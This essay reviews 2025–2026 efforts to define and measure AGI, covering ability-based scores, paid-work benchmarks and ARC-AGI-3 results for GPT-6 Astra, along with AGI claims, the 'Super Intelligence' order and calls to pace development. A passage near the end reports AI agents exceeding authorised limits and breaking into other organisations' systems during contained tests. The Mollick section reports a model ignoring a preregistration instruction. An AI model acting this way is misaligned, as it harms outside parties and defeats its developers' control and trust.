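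The value of a unilateral pause therefore depends on who else is competing and how close they are, and a laboratory under competitive pressure is poorly placed to judge this impartially. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to make that judgement each time instead of following one made in advance, as it did under the old policy.

Anthropic's alternative is for all the leading developers to accept the same limits, which would protect each of them from being overtaken. If this happened, it would be better than one company stopping alone. But if each laboratory will stop only when its rivals do, they all need a way to know whether the others have stopped.

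## 2025 to August 2026: measuring AGI ability by ability and job by job

A test for AGI has to cover everything people can do, whereas a safety framework needs tests for only a few dangerous abilities. Researchers designing an AGI test therefore have to list what people can do. In 2025 and 2026, some based their lists on psychologists' theories of the human mind, and others based theirs on paid work.

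### Ten abilities, ten marks each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. His more than 30 co-authors include Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claims of 2023.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence and gave each one 10% of the total. The theory draws on about a century of research in which people took many kinds of mental test and researchers looked at which scores tended to rise and fall together. It arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major individual intelligence tests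 now follow this theory.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
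| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone rotates it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple sums or react to a signal quickly | 3% | 3% |
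| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. A user could describe a meeting to it and get a good summary a minute later, but it would not reliably remember the meeting the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

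Developers can partly make up for the weakness by giving a model a large context window (the amount of material it can consider at once). A programmer can then paste in a whole codebase at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses working memory in place of long-term memory. It is expensive, and they don't expect it to work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Similarly, a model that searches the web can avoid inventing some facts without recalling what it learned in training any better.

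The total score depends on the weight given to each ability. GPT-5 would score 44% if long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage were left out. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

They specify tasks and give examples but don't set fixed questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't raise the score simply by training on one published dataset. But two careful graders may reach different totals.

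Many people with university degrees would not reach the human baseline of 100%, because it requires mastery of every ability on the list, including calculus and musical judgement. No sample of adults took all the tests to establish what a well-educated person would score.

### A high average with an ability missing

A system that scored 100% in nine of the ten abilities and zero in the tenth would average 90%, which looks close to AGI even if the missing ability is long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues point out this problem themselves and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

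Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. The usual average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, mark for mark. Fourati uses a family of averages in which one number, p, controls how far that can happen:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten abilities, each out of 100. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. At p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGI(p) over every p from −1 to 1.

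The first two rows below are Fourati's published results. The last two come from applying the formula to invented cases.

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at zero | 90% | 0% | About 36% |
| GPT-5 with 30% in memory storage | 61% | 55% | About 55% |

Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Fourati also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, which should be zero. The formula can't be computed when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This raises the geometric mean to 16% because it uses the tenth root of that millionth, which is about a quarter. The coherence measure depends much less on this substitution and would be about 22% without it.

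A bigger problem is that most of GPT-5's low coherence score is a penalty for a single zero rather than a result of unevenness elsewhere. As the last row shows, if the model went from no long-term memory to a poor one, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its coherence score would more than double. The penalty is reasonable if memory is indispensable, but the formula treats every ability on the list as indispensable. A deaf professor who scored zero for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of zero, although nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

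The score also depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within that ability, the 60% fell almost to zero, and almost anyone would score zero on something if the abilities were divided finely enough.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's first puzzle test. Those scores are closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages from tests with different scales can be similar by chance. The measure is more convincing as a warning that averages can mislead than as a replacement for them.

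### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the scores for different abilities, so they don't have to choose between averages. Their framework, dated March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

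The list overlaps with the earlier one but differs in ways that affect a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from memory, so a system that can't take in a new fact has a learning problem, while one that later loses the fact has a memory problem. They list forgetting as a useful ability because outdated information gets in the way.

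They recommend testing in three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, in several formats, and have an independent organisation check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large human comparison group.
3. For each faculty, work out the percentage of people the system outperforms, and show how uncertain that figure is.

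The result is a profile of ten percentages, one for each faculty. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further study, because no sample includes the full range of human talent.

Most people would fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher. Burnell and colleagues treat a weakness in even one faculty as proof that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. Most people would fail that test too, so the standard describes the combined range of human abilities better than the range of a typical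 person.

The framework's three sample profiles are hypothetical, so it doesn't yet assess any real system. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the questions. The researchers also criticise earlier efforts for covering too little of cognition and lacking solid human comparisons. Their plan would fix both faults, but someone first has to build the tests and recruit people for the human comparisons.

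### Whether one factor explains the scores

Krakauer found that one factor explains 90% of the variation in language models' test scores, which seems to suggest that a model's scores rise and fall together. If they do, ten separate measurements would be unnecessary. To check whether the factor merely reflects steady progress from model to model, Krakauer estimated how much each test's scores rose over time and removed that trend. The factor still explained 77% of the variation, so it isn't just a side effect of progress.

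There is less evidence for the "fall" in the title *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer compared models from different periods on four tests. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges that the later group is too small to confirm the change statistically.

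Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the common factor. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with doctoral-level science, as was school arithmetic with programming, but most pairs of tests now had negative correlations. The groupings are informative, but the negative correlations mostly result from removing the factor. When five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, what remains of each model's scores must roughly cancel out, so the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

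This method relies on differences between models' scores, so it also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. Krakauer's core tests were all written, and none covered long-term memory. A strong general factor among language models is therefore compatible with the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

### Tests made from paid work

Psychological tests don't show whether anyone would pay for a system's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. They also reject profit as evidence of general intelligence, because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars and is not generally intelligent.

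OpenAI published GDPval, a test of professional work, in September 2025. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how it works. OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

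The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index a month later, using projects that freelancers had already completed on the online marketplace Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers supplied the material, and the organisers narrowed 550 projects to 240. Each project includes the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The AI receives the brief and files, and reviewers, not actual clients, judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

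| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Real freelance projects |
| Usual product | Document, spreadsheet or email | Video, 3D model, design or sound |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, had the best score when GDPval came out. The 74% is the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Judges preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of tasks and rated the two equal in another 14%. Brand and Burnham count ties as successes because there may be little room to improve on a good professional's work.

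On the Remote Labor Index, the best system at launch completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5, which scored 57% on the test of ten abilities, completed four. The best score had risen only to 4.2% by February 2026, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher scores for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

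In early July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Fable 5 scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this earlier figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

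Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.5, an earlier model, scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software. The models have almost certainly improved a lot, though nobody can say how much of the sixfold rise is due to that improvement.

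The small sample of 240 projects adds more uncertainty. Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 20%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, too few to rank them confidently. Scale Labs reports that the reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly every project fails.

### Why the two tests differ so much

Little of the gap between 74% and 15.8% comes from the grading rules, because both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

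Brand and Burnham suggested that the freelance scores were low partly because the projects were long, but the Center for AI Safety later found evidence against this. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR, by contrast, assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. It summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. APEX-Agents uses tasks from banking, consulting and law that take experts only about two hours. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, although the experts who wrote it had deliberately made the tasks difficult and surrounded them with irrelevant files.

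The type of product matters more. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which suit language models. A freelancer's client may want an animation that matches a voiceover, or a 3D model of a ring that a jeweller could make. Models are weaker with images and sound. Some of the failures also come from the test setup, because the test computers run Linux and an agent has to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop.

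A freelance project also has to succeed as a whole. When Scale Labs examined the early failures, 46% involved poor quality, 36% had missing or unfinished parts, 18% had faulty files and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Many projects failed in more than one way. If a project had six independent parts and an AI had a 74% chance of doing each part well, all six would be good only 16% of the time. These numbers resemble the real scores by coincidence, but the example shows that both scores could accurately describe the same ability.

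Some faults are also easy to miss. One project required GPT-5.5 to redesign a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human reviewers about older AI models. The judge then passed 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6%. A well-written report can contain a similar fault, such as a wrong figure. Brand and Burnham don't know what GDPval's graders do to ensure they judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance, so GDPval's 74% may be somewhat too high.

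Neither test covers the whole economy. Both give the AI a complete brief and let it work alone, whereas most jobs involve questions, changes of plan and colleagues. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and any work that requires direct contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. GDPval leaves out jobs that people do mainly with their hands. A GDPval score of 74% means success at most of a set of self-contained office tasks, so it doesn't show that an AI meets the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work". Brand and Burnham expect that an AI with a near-perfect score would change office jobs without replacing them, as workers spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

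### Whether AGI is worth measuring at all

Other researchers thought the tests mattered less than the concept of general intelligence. In a *Nature* comment of February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues declared that human-level AGI had arrived. They relied on the breadth of what language models can do, from holding conversations that pass for human to solving olympiad mathematics. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either, and that it doesn't require a mind that works like ours. They also rejected the objection that the models had produced too little economic benefit, since a person can be intelligent without being productive.

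Chen and colleagues are right that many critics demand more of machines than of people, but their comparison works less well for learning. A chemist who knows no law could study it for three years and remember it, whereas GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflects a gap in its ability to acquire knowledge. They could rightly reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be highly intelligent. But such a person can't learn a new job as well as other people can, and the common definition of AGI requires learning as well as performance. Their claim is stronger if "general intelligence" means a broad ability to reason and solve problems than if it means being able to take a person's place.

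Burnell and colleagues call AGI a "critical milestone". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had rejected that description in a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*. A milestone should mark a point where something changes, and they saw no level of ability at which AI would suddenly transform the economy. Companies have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before AI can have that effect, which can take decades. They thought people might recognise AGI only in hindsight, as they did with the Industrial Revolution, whereas everyone could recognise the first nuclear explosion when it happened. They also distinguished capability from power, arguing that a very able system is dangerous mainly if people give it control over important things, which they can also do with a mediocre system.

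The results on paid work partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks without any abrupt change in employment, and freelance scores rose through a series of models with no obvious threshold for AGI. But slow adoption is less reassuring about harm. A person can use a model to attack a computer network before most employers have adopted it, and a laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these dangers depend on particular abilities, which people can test for without deciding whether a system is AGI, as laboratories already do under their safety frameworks.

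In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a group led by Borhane Blili-Hamelin went further, arguing that researchers should give up AGI as a guiding goal even if someone could define it. In their view, the term creates an illusion of agreement, because people who say they are working towards AGI may want quite different things. They argued that it also encourages weak science, because vague claims are hard to disprove, and that it makes value judgements, such as deciding that AGI must outperform people at paid work, look like technical choices. They recommended more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for the people AI affects.

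One reply is that researchers can make a broad goal specific. Hendrycks and colleagues turned "human-level" into tasks that a system can clearly fail, and showed that models with excellent mathematics had no lasting memory. A field that pursued only separate goals might have tested mathematics and memory separately and never noticed the contrast. The critics could respond, correctly, that a laboratory can work on memory without calling it progress towards AGI. But if researchers drop the term, companies will still use it in their missions and announcements, and fewer independent people will check what they mean by it. Blili-Hamelin's group has a better case against making AGI the field's single purpose than against studying it, because a researcher can measure how close a system is to AGI without wanting anyone to build one.

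## September to December 2026: the claim that AGI has arrived, and the calls to slow down

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Later that month, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI, and OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was more cautious than the headlines. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun, according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He expected people to look back in a few years and date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".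 OpenAI and Microsoft had stopped tying payments to AGI in April, so his use of the word had little financial effect. Altman, who had said a year earlier that AGI was "not a super useful term", also spoke of the launch as something people might recognise in hindsight.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put it more bluntly. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. TNW (2026) pointed out that both men's companies had supplied infrastructure for OpenAI. Their interest in the claim doesn't make it false. However, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang had already said in March that AGI "has already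 been achieved", which, if true, means Astra was not the model that achieved it.

Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Gary Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions", and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. The research firm Forrester criticised both sides in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It thought Huang's post sounded like marketing, and objected that Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition of 2025 but was now using a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus had not invented the list in response to Astra, but anyone who judges a system by two standards should explain which one it has to meet.

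### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The most striking evidence in Astra's favour came from ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of puzzle tests that Chollet began in 2019. In the earlier versions, the solver studied a few worked examples of a rule. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out how the game works, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

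The test measures whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize studied 458 people playing 135 games (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 30, and an AI that finishes in 24 is more efficient than the baseline. The baseline excludes people who never finish, so it is somewhat harder to beat than a typical person's performance.

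Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than earlier versions were. Each action gives the player a little more experience of the game, so a player who wins in fewer actions has learned from less experience. The count excludes the computing power the AI uses between actions.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and planned moves in a shorthand that it developed during play.

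### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize published two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it tested the model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that it could reuse earlier work. Using the Standard harness was like having to solve a long puzzle from your own notes each morning, without remembering the day before.

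ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. The table gives the scores and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
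| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's memory features, the amount of reasoning barely changed the score. Without them, it changed the score a lot but not consistently, and low reasoning effort scored worse than none. The harness therefore mattered more than the effort setting.

The table probably also explains a change that looked suspicious at the time. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed a score of 98.6%, but the announcement gave 99.9%. The first is the score for maximum effort and the second is the score for high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to its best result. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the shifting figures as "benchmaxxing", which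 means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. On this test the practice could have added only 1.3 points, compared with 37 from the change of harness.

The right harness depends on the question. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. A customer, however, buys a model together with its memory features, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage did this and gives the correct comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

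Basing the claim of AGI on the higher score raises another problem. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported that Anthropic's older model Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. If this self-reported result holds up, either Opus 5 was also AGI or a near-perfect score isn't enough to show AGI.

People also cost much less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. That would be about $139 a game if the run had covered all 135 games in the series, but it covered only one of the series' sets, so the actual cost per game was higher. ARC Prize points out that most of a participant's fee pays for time and willingness, and that the energy the brain uses would cost well under a cent as electricity.

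ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most situations in life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, said ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of AGI and doubted that any single test could cover the rest.

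### Tests passed, failed and not yet run

On 10 September, the AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests. It found evidence on several aspects of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. The results below are from its assessment of particular tests, and some are OpenAI's own figures.

| Test | What it requires | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
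| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that passes for human | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something the designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mastering unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
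| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and running computer systems | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answering expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Completing business tasks across several programs | 41.4% |

The scores in the lower half aren't exactly failures, because these tests have no agreed pass mark for AGI. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did set one for their bet, agreeing that a system that could do at least eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

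Wozniak's coffee test needs a robot, so a model without one has neither passed nor failed it. A critic can't use that missing result to show that Astra lacks an ability. But anyone who claims that Astra can do everything people can do needs evidence for each kind of task, so an untested ability is as much of an obstacle to that claim as a failed test.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it. The AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence about what OpenAI can build, but not about what Astra can do.

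Astra's results were weaker on office work, the kind of work OpenAI's Charter uses to define AGI. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on its overall index. Astra also ranked lower than Sol had on the firm's version of GDPval, the test drawn from 44 occupations, and did worse on customer support and on reasoning about long documents. Each task cost about 75% more on average across the general tests. A model can improve enormously at mathematics and games without getting better at office work. Researchers call such an uneven mix of abilities a jagged profile.

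Researchers who had used "AGI" for years disagreed mostly about the definition. Musser interviewed three of them in September for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas still thought, as he had in 2023, that AGI arrived when models mastered language. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would need to read less, not the entire internet. Goertzel had used Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His observation would count in favour of AGI under the common definition, which requires a system to match people but doesn't require it to surprise them.

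### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In November, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defined AGI before testing Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2. He meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

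He then gave the model large projects with short instructions:

- It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing programs, and wrote six games that ran on the first try.
- It designed a business that would tell equipment salespeople about public projects before the bidding opened, after screening 22 ideas and reading the agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.
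- It rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. The model noticed neither problem.
- It wrote an economics paper estimating that registrations of new companies rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick rated the research design above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

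The paper also shows where the model fell short. It is 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism by adding more analysis and cut nothing. Mollick had asked the model to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, which prevents researchers from adjusting a hypothesis to fit their results. It never did, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. No person has checked the whole paper. An expert who worked this quickly but missed such faults would need close supervision.

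Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He ran few trials and judged them himself, and no human experts attempted the same projects for comparison. But because he gave a definition, readers can dispute his verdict by pointing to a task, which they can't do with Huang's verdict.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

The US government adopted a more ambitious term than AGI. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their official communications. Croxton (2026) had pointed out a few days earlier, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that researchers already used the term for something else.

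The order uses "superintelligence" for the same systems that the law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It doesn't claim that any system is smarter than people. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Federal agencies must therefore use the new term even for a spam filter, because it predicts which messages are junk.

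This was meant to be temporary. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflected the abilities of the most advanced systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the law. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. A new definition could matter a good deal if Congress adopted it, because other laws use the current one to determine which products they cover.

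Trump tried to spread the term beyond the government. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered people who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process, and that companies could challenge it as a violation of free speech.

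Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's public image, at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter limits on the technology. The renaming has little to do with whether AGI exists, but it makes the term "Super Intelligence" less useful, because in a federal document it can now mean anything from a spam filter to a system that surpasses all of humanity.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

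While companies and officials argued over names, some AI agents were acting outside the limits their developers had set. In several incidents during 2026, models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests that were meant to be contained. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised limits in almost half the cases in one set of security tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and good behaviour in one set of tests doesn't guarantee it elsewhere.

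OpenAI had already paused some of its work on Astra over the summer. In September it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. By late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

Some employees of frontier laboratories wanted more and published an open letter, which Mowshowitz cites when he asks what "pacing the frontier" should mean (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

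### The proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing dramatically faster since about the summer. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry control the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause even if other developers did not.

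Altman agreed with the call for pacing but distinguished it from stopping. OpenAI also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside audits. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

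On 30 November Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles for a law, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not only when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
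3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
5. A qualified agency can hold back models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose values for these thresholds.

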